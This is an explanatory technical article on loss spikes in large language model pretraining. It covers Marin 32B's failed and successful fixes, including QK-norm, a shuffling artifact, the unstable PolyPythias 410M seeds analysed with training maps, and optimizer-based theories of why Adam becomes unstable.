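At about step 56,400, the team lowered the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2. The gradient norm was usually around 0.2, and much larger values often came shortly before a loss spike. As in OPT-175B, the lower threshold kept batches with unusually large gradients from dominating Adam's averages.

The spikes continued. Even a gradient of ordinary size can produce a large update if it falls mainly on weights whose recent gradients were tiny.

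Marin's retrospective reports that the update norm always spiked first in the team's plots, followed by the gradient norm and then the loss. This order makes sense if an oversized update moves the weights to a place where the next batches produce large gradients. It also fits the theory that Adam's second-moment estimate lags behind changing gradients. The retrospective does not report how often the update norm spiked without a loss spike following, so it is unclear how useful update spikes are as a warning.

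From about step 72,200, the software therefore limited the updates themselves. It tracked the average μ and standard deviation σ of the update norm over 128 steps, and clipped an update Δ_t if

$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert > \mu + 2\sigma$$

If the average were 1.00 and the standard deviation 0.05, for example, the limit would be 1.10, and an update with a norm of 1.50 would shrink by 27%. The limit is tight enough that, if update norms followed a normal distribution, about one step in 44 would exceed it with nothing wrong. But if the norm rose slowly, the limit would rise with it.

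This clipping did not prevent the spikes either, though the team thought it might have made them milder. Its failure suggests that oversized updates were not the whole cause. They may have been an early sign of another problem, or a series of updates just under the limit may have done similar damage.

The team also accidentally turned off update clipping for a few thousand steps somewhere between steps 74,000 and 80,000, just as the instability was getting worse. According to the retrospective, this may have contributed. It cannot be the full explanation, because the team could not avoid spikes at step 80,000 even with the clipping in place.

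The team's other safeguard was to skip suspicious updates, following a tip from Luca Soldaini, who worked on OLMo 2. OLMo's version (OLMo-core, *Source code for olmo_core.optim.skip_step_optimizer*) skips an update if the latest loss or gradient norm is too far above its recent average.

Marin's two accounts differ on what triggered a skipped update in the 32B run. According to the retrospective, it was the update norm, with the same limit of two standard deviations over 128 steps. The live report mentions outliers in the loss and gradient. The second version is more plausible, because skipping every update above the limit would have left none to clip. However, by the time a loss-based test detects a high loss, an earlier update has already changed the weights, and skipping can only keep the next one from making matters worse.

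### The spike that did not settle back

Around step 80,000, the loss rose slightly and then settled at a higher level than before. Marin's live report calls this the "Bad Spike", although it says that in absolute terms the spike "was nothing". According to the report, it was unclear why the loss failed to come back down. The K2 Team's automatic restart rule could miss a spike like this, because the rule requires the loss to get very high at least once.

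From this point the team could no longer avoid spikes, even with all its safeguards. It went back to the checkpoint at step 80,000 and first tried skipping the step where the trouble had started, but this did not solve the problem.

The next attempt, which the team called "necromancy", rebuilt part of the optimizer's saved state. Update clipping relies on a record of recent update norms, and the checkpoint presumably lacked a valid one because the clipping had been off. The engineers copied the record from the last good checkpoint and restarted. Gradients were stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned.

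The team then replaced AdamW with Muon, an optimizer that reshapes the averaged gradient of each weight matrix so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. They used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻³ but kept the AdamW schedule to avoid retuning everything. The loss looked better at first, partly because the learning rate was still warming up. Then this branch spiked too, slightly later than the original run. Its loss eventually began to climb, and the team abandoned it.

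Muon's failure is weak evidence that Adam's second-moment estimate did not cause the instability, since Muon does not use that estimate for the matrices it trains. The evidence is weak because the team had not tuned Muon for this model, so Muon could have caused new problems. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three models, the largest with 400 billion parameters, that trained with Muon for 10 to 17 trillion tokens each without a loss spike. Muon can work at this scale, but those results are little help in judging a switch to it in the middle of an unstable run.

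### Adding QK-norm to a trained model

The team finally switched to the Qwen3 32B architecture, which has QK-norm, and left every other dimension the same. They loaded the weights from step 80,000, kept the optimizer's averages, and raised the learning rate from a low value over 1,000 steps.

Adding normalization to a trained model changes its output immediately. Before the switch, an attention head could focus sharply on a few tokens by producing long query and key vectors, but QK-norm discards their lengths. If the learned gains started at 1, as is usual, attention scores were initially capped at about 11.3, so heads that had relied on higher scores had to adjust, while the embeddings and feed-forward layers kept what they had learned.

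The loss jumped and then recovered quickly. According to Marin's live report, it caught up with the old curve in about 6.5 billion tokens, dipped below it, and settled slightly below it. Marin's retrospective gives about 10 billion tokens. At 33.6 million tokens per step, the recovery took about 190 steps by the first figure and 300 by the second. The figures may differ only because they use different endpoints for the recovery.

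Either way, the loss recovered during the 1,000-step warmup. If the warmup was linear, the learning rate was only about 20% to 30% of its peak when the loss recovered. A low learning rate reduces the loss by itself, so the recovery looks somewhat faster than it would have at the full rate. The slight improvement that lasted past the warmup is better evidence that the model had lost nothing important.

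The spikes disappeared. The run continued for another 80,000 steps, as long as the whole unstable phase, and trained on another 2.7 trillion tokens. The result adds to Ai2's mixed evidence on QK-norm, which did not work well alone in OLMo 2 but prevented a large gradient spike in OLMoE. Marin 32B normalized the input of each block, as most models do, and stopped spiking without OLMo 2's output normalization.

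### Was the fault in attention?

According to the retrospective, the instability came from the model's attention and not from the state of its optimizer. The second half of this conclusion is well supported, mainly by the failed restart. Even with a β₂ of 0.999, only about 5% of Adam's old second-moment estimate remains after 3,000 steps, so leftover damage in the optimizer's averages is unlikely to explain spikes that return after a few thousand steps. The weights, or the settings and architecture, must have kept producing the problem. The successful branch also kept Adam's averages, but that shows little because most of their contents would have faded during the warmup.

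The optimizer's settings could still have been the cause, even though its saved state was ruled out. Neither account mentions trying a lower peak learning rate, which was the main remedy for OPT-175B. The retrospective notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-norm, so better-tuned settings might have been enough.

QK-norm can also act like a lower learning rate for part of the model. If every weight in the query matrix doubles, normalization cancels the change and the queries stay the same. But Adam's updates do not double, so each one changes the matrix by half as much in relative terms. The effective learning rate of the query and key matrices therefore falls as their weights grow. QK-norm may have helped in this way as well as by limiting attention scores.

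A control run would have started from the same checkpoint with the same warmup but without QK-norm. The warmup could have stabilized training temporarily, but it is unlikely to have prevented spikes for 80,000 steps. QK-norm is a much more likely explanation.

The evidence that the problem began in attention is weaker. Attention scores that grew before the spikes would be direct evidence, but the retrospective doesn't report any such measurements. Limiting the scores could also help if the disturbance started elsewhere, by keeping it from growing as it passed through attention.

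The team had made this kind of measurement for an earlier problem. On a side branch of the 8B run, the loss began creeping upward as the learning rate fell to very low values. Resetting the optimizer and removing weight decay did not help. According to Marin's 8B retrospective, the team then tracked the size of each part of the model and found that the matrix that produces the logits was growing out of control. Adding z-loss fixed the problem. *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the live report on that branch, notes that the matrix's gradient had exploded well before the loss rose. The engineers had therefore identified the failing part before they chose the fix, whereas in the 32B run they inferred it from the fix that worked.

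### A lasting shift from poor shuffling

The 32B run's training loss changed unexpectedly again near step 190,000, during the cooldown, a final phase in which the team lowered the learning rate and mixed in higher-quality text. The loss moved to a new level and stayed there, although the data mixture had not changed. The loss on separate evaluation text was unaffected, so the model had probably not been damaged. Marin's retrospective attributes the shift to how the software shuffled the training data.

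The software chose the order with a formula. For a dataset of N blocks, the block it read at position x was

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

where a and b are fixed whole numbers and a shares no factor with N. The formula visits every block exactly once and needs almost no memory, because the software can compute any position when required. But it mixes poorly if a is very small or very close to N. With 1,000 blocks, a = 3 and b = 0, the first 50 reads are blocks 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 147. If the dataset is stored source by source, all of these may come from the same source. The proportions of the datasets in Marin's mixture stayed fixed, but the text drawn from within one dataset could still change abruptly.

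The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown with a Feistel shuffle. This method writes a block's position as a binary number, splits it into a left half L and a right half R, and mixes them over several rounds:

$$L_{i+1} = R_i, \qquad R_{i+1} = L_i \oplus F(R_i, k_i)$$

The symbol ⊕ compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ. F is a scrambling function, and each round i uses a different key, k_i. Every round is reversible, so the software still reads each block exactly once, but neighbouring positions end up far apart.

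The shift did not return in the second cooldown, and validation losses improved. But the team had also replaced the mathematics data, partly because test questions had leaked into it, and added Python code at about step 174,000, so the rerun does not isolate the effect of the shuffle. The explanation is still convincing because the formula has a known weakness and the evaluation loss stayed steady through the original shift. Since the formula is deterministic, the team could have computed exactly which text the model was training on near step 190,000, but the retrospective does not report that check.

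The Bad Spike is unlikely to have been a change in the text too, although the old shuffle was also in use at step 80,000. If harder text had caused the rise, the Muon and QK-norm branches should have reached it at the same step as the original run, assuming they read the data in the same order. Instead, the Muon branch made its bad shift later than the original run, and the QK-norm branch settled at a slightly lower loss than before. Evaluation losses from before and after the spike would be a better test, but neither account discusses them.

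The finished model averaged 65.2 on the retrospective's 19 benchmarks, compared with 63.2 for OLMo 2 32B. About 42% of its training tokens came from the unstable phase, so frequent spikes did not prevent a competitive result. Without a smooth run to compare, it is unclear whether the spikes lowered the model's score.

### Marin's 2026 models

Marin's next large models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Dial reports no loss spikes in two of them: a 129-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens and a 67-billion-parameter model called Snowball, trained on 10 trillion. Both finished within 1% of the team's target loss. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball's base version beat Marin 32B on the set of tests published at the 32B's launch, using a tenth of the compute.

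The 535-billion-parameter model then trained on 18 trillion tokens. A couple of weeks into the run, Hall said it was going "almost boringly well", with little numerical trouble. Dial's plot of the full run shows no rollbacks.

The design includes QK-norm with a fixed multiplier of 1.3 instead of learned gains, so training cannot gradually raise the limit on attention scores. It also has z-loss, a normalization layer after the embedding like BLOOM's, and a version of Muon that constrains the size of weight matrices. Because the design differs from the 32B in so many ways, the smooth curves do not show how much QK-norm contributed.

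This time the team looked for instabilities before launch. In a small model whose embedding was subject to the size constraint, the largest spike in the embedding's gradient was about 6 times the median at the original learning rate. The spike grew to about 60 times the median when the embedding's learning rate was raised by 20%, and to about 700 times when it was raised by 40%. The team fixed the problem by removing the constraint from the embedding. It also found that long training runs without z-loss could diverge even when the optimizer constrained the output matrix, because the learned gain just before that matrix kept growing.

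## PolyPythias: two unstable runs among fifty

Meta, LLM360 and Marin each trained their large model only once, so nobody knows how often the loss would have spiked under the same recipe with a different random seed. The fifty much smaller PolyPythias runs make it possible to compare seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports loss spikes in only two of them, and both ended with unusually low accuracy.

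The runs extend Pythia, a suite of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Pythia's developers trained each model once because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million, according to *Pythia* (2023). PolyPythias keeps the cost down by stopping at 410 million parameters. It covers five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), with nine new runs at each size and the existing Pythia run as the tenth.

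Each run used the Pile and lasted 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens per run. The team saved 154 checkpoints per run: one before training, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 on.

In these runs, the seed affects both the order of the data and which documents share a sequence, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* release page lists six additional 160M runs that separate the effects of the data and the initial weights, three with only the data seed changed and three with only the initial weights changed. There are no such runs at the other sizes.

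At 14M and 31M, the tenth run differs from the other nine in training data as well as seed. According to Pythia Paths, an independent set of notes on the Pythia releases, the original models of these sizes used a version of the Pile with duplicate documents removed, while the nine new runs used the standard version. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* confirms this for the 14M model. The mix-up does not affect the 410M runs, where both outliers occurred.

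### Two outliers at 410M

The two runs with loss spikes were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. Van der Wal and colleagues plot the losses of both runs but do not define a spike or say at which steps the spikes began.

Two of the ten 410M runs spiked, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. None of the forty smaller runs spiked, which fits Ai2's finding that larger models spike more often. If the two spiking runs were a random pair from the fifty, there would be about a 4% chance that both were 410M runs.

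The team separately looked for outliers in accuracy, using the final checkpoints' scores on four tests: ARC Easy and SciQ (science questions), PIQA (physical common sense) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). It counted a run as an outlier if its score was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten runs for that test and model size, and reports that only the two spiking runs met this threshold.

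This rule works poorly when two of ten runs are bad, because the bad runs inflate the standard deviation. If eight runs had the same score and the other two tied at a lower one, those two would lie exactly two standard deviations below the mean, however large the gap. Two of the ten runs can therefore never both fall more than two standard deviations below the mean on the same test.

Other figures in the paper, discussed below, put seed 4's average score over the four tests at about −2.8. With ten runs, no score can be lower than −3, so seed 4 must have scored below −2 on every test. Only one of ten runs can score below −2 on a given test, so seed 3 could not have done so on any of them. The team may have applied the rule differently than the paper describes, for example by setting seed 4 aside first. Seed 3 scored clearly below the eight stable runs, but its drop was much smaller than seed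 4's.

### How a training map works

To see how the outlier runs differed internally, the team used training maps, a method that Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, introduced. A training map assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states on the basis of its weights, without using the loss or any test scores. For PolyPythias, the procedure was as follows:

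1. Compute 14 statistics for every checkpoint. They include the average size of the weight matrices, the mean, median and variance of the weights and of the biases (constants that a layer adds to its output), and several measures of the matrices' singular values. These are the factors by which a matrix stretches inputs in different directions.
2. Standardize each statistic across the ten seeds of a model size, so that it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
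3. Fit a hidden Markov model with five states to the resulting sequences.
4. Use the fitted model to label each checkpoint with its most plausible state. Each run becomes a sequence of 154 labels.
5. Draw the states as points and the transitions that occurred as arrows between them.

A hidden Markov model treats the statistics as noisy readings of a state that nobody observes directly. If $z_t$ is the list of 14 standardized statistics at checkpoint t and $s_t$ is the state, the model gives a whole run the probability

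$$p(z_{1:T}, s_{1:T}) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{N}(z_t;\,\mu_{s_t},\Sigma_{s_t})$$

Here T is 154. The first product contains the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the current state. The second contains normal distributions, with a separate mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ for each state k. The Baum–Welch algorithm adjusts the transition probabilities, means and covariances to make the observed sequences more probable.

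Hu and colleagues used 40 seeds for each of several small tasks and held out a fifth of the runs to choose the number of states. They also tested the link between maps and stability experimentally. All 40 runs of an ordinary image classifier took the same path through the map. When the team removed two components known to stabilize training, some runs took detours through extra states and learned more slowly. Because the team made this change deliberately, the result is better evidence that instability can change a map than PolyPythias could provide.

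The five states may not be real phases of learning, because the method would also divide a smooth drift into five. In the 14M runs, the transitions came on average at about steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000. The last four states each lasted between 33,000 and 36,000 steps, as one might expect if the method had cut a gradual change into equal parts.

### The path of the outlier runs

In 48 of the 50 runs, the map was a straight line from state 0 through states 1, 2 and 3 to state 4. The maps of the two outlier runs had forks, van der Wal and colleagues' term for returns to an earlier state. These runs never moved from state 2 to state 3. They jumped to state 4 and then fell back to state 0 or 1.

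The team ranked the statistics by how strongly they influenced each transition. The numbers below are changes in standard deviations.

| Transition | Runs | Most influential changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 → 3 | stable only | median bias −0.44, weight size −0.42, variance of weights −0.50 |
| 2 → 4 | outliers only | largest singular value +1.41, variance of biases +1.79, variance of singular values +1.71 |
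| 4 → 0 | outliers only | evenness of weights +2.76, variance of biases −2.43, variance of singular values −2.99 |
| 4 → 1 | outliers only | evenness of weights +2.20, variance of singular values −2.21, largest singular value −1.94 |

The row for 2 → 4 suggests that a few directions in the weight matrices came to dominate the rest. In the two transitions back to earlier states, that dominance disappeared abruptly and accuracy fell sharply. Evenness is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Apart from a constant, it is the inverse of the measure Merrill used to find outlier features in OLMo, so its rise means unusually large weights became less prominent.

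Van der Wal and colleagues compare this to earlier work on small language models, in which the singular values first became more uniform and then suddenly degenerated. The outlier runs seem to show the reverse order, with the variance of the singular values rising before it collapsed, so the resemblance may be superficial.

The statistics are averages over all the weight matrices, so they also cannot show where in the network the instability began. The first change could have come from a growing query or key matrix, which would fit Marin's diagnosis of its 32B model, or from a growing matrix in a feed-forward layer. Since the checkpoints are public, anyone could compute the same statistics for each matrix separately.

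### An early departure, seen in hindsight

According to van der Wal and colleagues, the outlier runs left the usual path long before their test scores fell. Both entered state 2 too early and then failed to reach state 3. If weight statistics reliably revealed instability this early, engineers could stop or repair a run before its scores fell.

"Too early" is hard to define at 410M. The eight stable runs entered state 2 at step 35,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 24,100 steps, compared with 3,500 or less at the smaller sizes. Some stable 410M runs must therefore have entered state 2 long before others, so an early entry would have been weak evidence of instability. The jump from state 2 to state 4 is more distinctive because no stable run made it.

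The comparison with test scores also somewhat exaggerates how early the maps gave warning. The maps have a point every 1,000 steps, but after step 3,000 the team tested accuracy only every 10,000 steps, so a score could have been falling for several thousand steps before the next test revealed it. The training loss is available at much finer intervals, but the paper does not report how many steps passed between when a run left the usual path and its first loss spike, so it is unclear whether the maps gave warning of the spikes or only recorded them.

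The early labels may also depend on later events. The team fitted the hidden Markov model to complete runs, including the collapses, and the usual ways of assigning states use the whole sequence. An engineer at step 40,000, without the later checkpoints, might have obtained different labels. A fair test would fit the model to other runs and label each checkpoint without using later ones.

### How well the maps predict accuracy

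Van der Wal and colleagues counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state, and used a linear regression to predict final accuracy from the five counts. They measured accuracy as the average of a run's standardized scores on the four tests. The regression's R², the share of the variation in accuracy that it accounts for, was 0.75 for the 14M models, 0.64 at 31M, 0.41 at 70M, 0.03 at 160M and 0.99 at 410M.

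The five counts always add up to 154, so only four of them can vary freely. With ten runs, four columns of random numbers would give an average R² of 4/9, or 0.44. The result at 70M is therefore no better than chance. At 14M and 31M, the run trained on different data may have raised the R².

The value of 0.99 at 410M is far above chance, but it depends mainly on one run. The team also applied hidden Markov models fitted to the smaller sizes to the 410M checkpoints, and repeated the regression with the resulting state counts:

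| Model size used to define the states | R² at 410M | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Other eight seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.18 | −1.12 | −0.21 | 0.01 to 0.39 |
| 31M | 0.97 | −0.56 | −2.78 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| 70M | 0.97 | −0.60 | −2.75 | 0.19 to 0.67 |
| 160M | 0.96 | −0.58 | −2.74 | 0.25 to 0.69 |
| 410M | 0.99 | −0.57 | −2.80 | 0.29 to 0.49 |

The values for individual seeds are almost certainly predicted accuracies, although the paper calls them regression coefficients. A regression on state counts has one coefficient for each state, not for each run. The values also add up to zero in every row, apart from rounding, and their squares reproduce the R² values, as predictions from this kind of regression would.

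In the last row, seed 4 contributes about four fifths of the sum of squares. A regression whose only predictor was an indicator for seed 4 would reach an R² of about 0.89, and adding an indicator for seed 3 would raise it to about 0.98. The state counts can easily distinguish these two runs because only they took the abnormal path. The R² of 0.99 therefore confirms that the runs with strange maps had low accuracy, but it provides almost no evidence about whether maps can rank ordinary runs. Van der Wal and colleagues could have checked this by repeating the regression on only the eight stable seeds.

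Hu and colleagues recommend interpreting such regressions only when they are statistically significant. That criterion would not have been enough here, because a single extreme run can make a standard test highly significant. Leaving out each run in turn and predicting its score from the other nine would be more informative, though the regression could estimate the effect of an abnormal path only if at least one outlier remained in the sample.

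Prediction also failed early in training, when it would have been most useful. The team needed data from at least the first 120,000 of each run's 143,000 steps, or 84% of the compute, to predict final accuracy reliably. Pythia Paths likewise concludes that the maps don't help decide whether to stop a run early. Counting states may be a poor way to use an early departure, since the counts barely change when a run first jumps from state 2 to state 4. An alarm triggered by the jump itself could be faster, but two outliers are too few to estimate how often it would be right.

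### How standardization can affect the map

Hu and colleagues standardized each run over time, using only that run's statistics. The PolyPythias team standardized across seeds, so an unstable run could change the standardized values of the stable ones.

Suppose a statistic equals 1.0 in all ten runs, then rises to 1.5 in two of them. The mean becomes 1.1 and the standard deviation 0.2. After standardization, the two unstable runs are at +2 and the other eight are at −0.5, although their raw values haven't changed. The shifts that define the transition from state 2 to state 3, which only the stable runs made, are between 0.42 and 0.50 standard deviations. Some of that transition could in principle reflect the unstable runs moving away from the stable ones.

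This problem arises only if the team standardized each checkpoint separately, as its description literally says. But that would also have removed any trend common to all the runs, making it hard to explain why they passed through the states in the same order. The team may instead have pooled all the checkpoints of a given model size. The outliers would then stretch the scale, which could hide small differences between stable runs, but they would not create a shift at a particular step.

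The 31M, 70M and 160M models had no outlier runs, so seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model did not influence their states. As the table shows, these states still separated the two outliers from the other 410M runs. The states from the 14M models did not separate both, because they gave seed 4 a nearly normal prediction. The abnormal paths are therefore probably real, but the exact boundaries between states are less reliable.

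### Did the spikes cause the low accuracy?

The order of events is consistent with at least two explanations. One is that the weights developed a few dominant directions, which made the runs unstable, and the spikes then destroyed some of what the models had learned. Another is that the same change in the weights caused the spikes and separately made the models worse, in which case preventing the spikes would not have prevented the loss of accuracy.

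The sudden drops in test scores favour the first explanation, because slow deterioration would more likely cause a gradual decline. But a collapse in the weights could also cause a spike and a drop in accuracy at the same time. Accuracy can also fall without any spikes, as it did in all the smaller PolyPythias models between about steps 10,000 and 100,000, especially in the smallest. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to saturation, in which a small model's internal vectors have too few dimensions for the predictions it has to make.

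An experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could take seed 4 at a checkpoint after it left the usual path but before its first spike, and continue training with a lower learning rate or different data until a branch did not spike. If that branch ended with normal accuracy, the spike probably caused the original run's low accuracy. If its accuracy was still low, the earlier change in the weights would be the better explanation. They would also need to treat a stable seed the same way, because a new learning rate affects accuracy by itself.

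The origin of the change is also unknown. The six 160M runs with separate seeds for data and initial weights don't help, because neither those seeds nor that size produced an outlier. At 410M, researchers could train one model with seed 4's initial weights and a stable seed's data, and another with the stable seed's initial weights and seed 4's data. Both runs are possible because EleutherAI released the shuffled data for every seed. Each would take roughly 7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or about nine days on eight A100 GPUs at 40% of their maximum speed. If neither run spiked, the cause might be an interaction between the weights and the data, as Ai2's experiments with repeated text would suggest.

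### Later studies that used the two seeds

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared models by the probabilities they gave to 10,000 texts. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two models' predictions are. Seeds 3 and 4 were again outliers, and the team excluded both. This supports the original identification, because the method uses neither the four tests nor the weight statistics. At the end of training, the KL divergence between the seven other new 410M seeds was about 0.1 bits per byte, compared with 0.28 between the original 410M and 1B Pythia models.

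Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 at every size. They do not mention in their main text that seed 3 is an outlier at 410M. Using KL divergence, they found that models with different seeds became more alike early in training, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models converged more in the last phase. Four of the ten pairs of 410M runs include seed 3, so the outlier could have made the 410M models look less alike than they normally are. Removing it would probably strengthen the finding about larger models.

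Fehlauer and colleagues also describe the loss as falling steadily throughout training, even though seed 3 had loss spikes. They averaged over seeds, and their checkpoints are far apart late in the run, with none between steps 64,000 and 128,000, so a spike could easily be missing from their loss curve.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) covers all ten 410M seeds, including both outliers, at similarly spaced checkpoints. Its analysis excludes a GPT-2 seed with a known fault but does not exclude the two Pythia outliers. No published study appears to have retrained either seed or traced its instability to a particular layer or batch of text.

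## Why spikes happen and which fixes address the cause

The cause of the two unstable PolyPythias runs is unknown, and most teams training larger models changed too much at once to learn what had gone wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for causes in small models and simple equations, where they can vary one thing at a time. The mechanisms they propose can work together. For example, one might leave a model vulnerable for thousands of steps until another sets off the spike.

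### Steps too large for the local curvature

Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, a weight at distance x from the lowest point adds about ½λx² to the loss, where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x_t$$

The weight approaches the bottom if ηλ is below 2. At 2.2, each step overshoots and lands 1.2 times as far away on the other side. The loss grows with the square of the distance, so it rises 1.44-fold per step and about 38-fold in ten steps. The stability threshold is therefore a curvature of 2/η. A network has a different curvature in every direction, and one direction above the threshold is enough to make training unstable.

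Adam's threshold is different because Adam averages gradients and rescales them. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that Adam becomes unstable roughly when

$$\lambda_{\max}(P^{-1}H) > \frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta}, \qquad P = \mathrm{diag}(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, here the largest curvature in any direction after Adam's rescaling. With a β₁ of 0.9, the threshold is 38/η, or 19 times its value without momentum. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that this is one reason Adam is so forgiving. But the rescaling can also cause trouble, because when gradients shrink, v shrinks too, and the rescaled curvature rises even if the loss surface has not changed.

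Crossing the threshold is a normal part of training, so it does not by itself explain an occasional spike. When Cohen and colleagues trained small networks on the whole dataset at every step, the rescaled curvature usually rose to the threshold and stayed near it. They saw similar effects with ordinary batches, especially large ones.

Recovery also needs explaining, because on a perfect quadratic the loss would keep growing once training became unstable. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two weights and a loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The loss is zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the loss's curvature across it is w₁² + w₂². With a learning rate of 0.95, training is unstable where this curvature exceeds 2.11. Weights that start where it is higher jump back and forth across the curve, and the loss rises tenfold within two steps. They then settle where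 the curvature is 2.01. It is still an open question whether spikes in large runs work this way.

Lowering the learning rate raises the threshold, which fits its partial success in OPT-175B and BigScience's 104B model. The chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* also stopped spiking at much lower learning rates, but they learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. In *K2-Horizon*, the largest model had ten spike episodes during the last 24,500 steps of mid-training, when it trained at a tenth of its peak learning rate. All ten peaked below 6 on the K2 Team's scale, compared with a median peak of about 17 in the first phase of pretraining.

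This is weak evidence for the curvature explanation, because smaller steps would help with almost any kind of instability. K2-Horizon's mid-training also changed the data and context length. None of the six teams reports measuring the rescaled curvature before a spike, which would be direct evidence.

### A second-moment estimate that lags behind the gradient

If a steady gradient suddenly becomes ten times as large, Adam's second-moment estimate v takes time to catch up. Ignoring momentum, the first step after the jump grows by a factor of

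$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{\beta_2 + 100\,(1-\beta_2)}}$$

This is about 9.5 with a β₂ of 0.999 and 4.1 with a β₂ of 0.95.

*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) tested this explanation on CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. The experimenters measured how out of date v was in each layer:

$$\mathrm{RMS}_t = \sqrt{\mathrm{mean}\left(g_t^2 / v_t\right)}$$

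The value stays near 1 when v is a good estimate. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight steps after a jump in this value in the model's first layer. A loss spike had about a 1% chance of falling in such a window by coincidence. In other layers, the value did not predict loss spikes. Loss spikes became more common with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates, and lowering β₂ removed them.

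The same experiments are also relevant to the FP16 failures at Meta and BigScience. In one spike, v became outdated first. Activations and gradients then surged, some gradients overflowed, and the loss scale dropped many times. A collapsing loss scale can therefore result from a spike that began in the optimizer.

A lag in v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, can also cause spikes when the curvature of the loss is constant. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a single weight on the loss ½θ², whose curvature is always 1. Gradient descent converged, but Adam spiked even at learning rates far below the limit at which gradient descent becomes unstable.

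In one run with a β₂ of 0.99, the spike developed as follows:

1. The loss fell, so the gradient shrank and v decayed.
2. At step 782, the rescaled curvature crossed the stability threshold and the gradient began to grow.
3. The gradient was still too small to affect v, which kept decaying. By step 845, the square root of v had fallen by about another 27%, making the instability worse.
4. The gradient finally became large enough to raise v. The steps shrank, and the loss fell again.

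With β₁ at 0.6 and β₂ at 0.5, the second-moment estimate v responded immediately and the loss only oscillated. This helps explain why most threshold crossings are harmless, because a spike occurs only if the optimizer stays unstable for some time.

Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. For a 10-million-parameter model, they measured the rescaled curvature in the direction of the gradient:

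$$\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}} = \frac{g^\top \hat H g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

Here Ĥ is the Hessian after Adam's rescaling, including the effect of momentum. The loss spiked whenever this curvature stayed above the threshold for three steps in a row, and all seven spikes met this condition. The test uses the value from the following step, so it identifies spikes but could not have forecast them. In a 187-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, lowering β₂ from 0.999 made spikes less frequent. Measuring curvature in much larger models still takes a lot of compute.

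Lag in Adam's second-moment estimate is harder to blame for spikes in the large runs, because most of them already used a β₂ of 0.95. If a gradient grows tenfold and keeps its direction, the lag makes steps at most about 11% larger at 0.95, after accounting for momentum. At 0.999, steps become about 5.2 times as large after 17 steps. The relative increase could be larger if gradients had been cancelling out before the jump. OPT-175B, K2-65B and all six K2-Horizon models still spiked at 0.95, and lowering β₂ to that value did not fix BigScience's 104B run.

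Marin's 32B run gives mixed evidence for this explanation. The update norm spiked first, as the explanation predicts, but limiting it did not stop the spikes. The fix in the CLIP experiments divided a layer's learning rate by RMS_t whenever RMS_t exceeded 1. Marin's rule instead used the norm of the whole update, so a dangerous change in one small layer could have been too small a part of the total to trigger it. However, Marin's switch to Muon, which does not use v for most weights, also failed.

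Deliberately changing the batch size can also cause spikes. *COPUS* describes a system that raises the batch size and the learning rate during training, and attributes the spikes that follow to an outdated v. That explanation is doubtful because larger batches usually give smaller, less noisy gradients, so an old v would be too large and would make the steps smaller. The higher learning rate is a simpler explanation.

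### Layers that go quiet and then move all at once

*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog et al., 2023) proposes an explanation for training instability based on Meta's runs of models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. The 546B model had prominent spikes, the 65B model was moderately unstable, and the two smaller models had no explosive divergences.

The theory concerns gradients that are correlated over time, meaning that a weight receives nearly the same gradient at successive steps. It runs as follows:

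1. An early layer learns useful features, and its gradients fall below ε, the constant in Adam's divisor.
2. Because ε now dominates the divisor, the layer's updates shrink to almost nothing.
3. The layer's weights barely change and the batches are large, so its gradients look much the same from one step to the next.
4. A rare batch pushes the gradients above ε. Adam's rescaling takes full effect, and nearly every weight in the layer moves by about the full learning rate at once.
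5. The loss rises and the gradients grow further, in a chain reaction.
6. The gradients begin to vary again and lose their correlation. In most cases, the loss then recovers.

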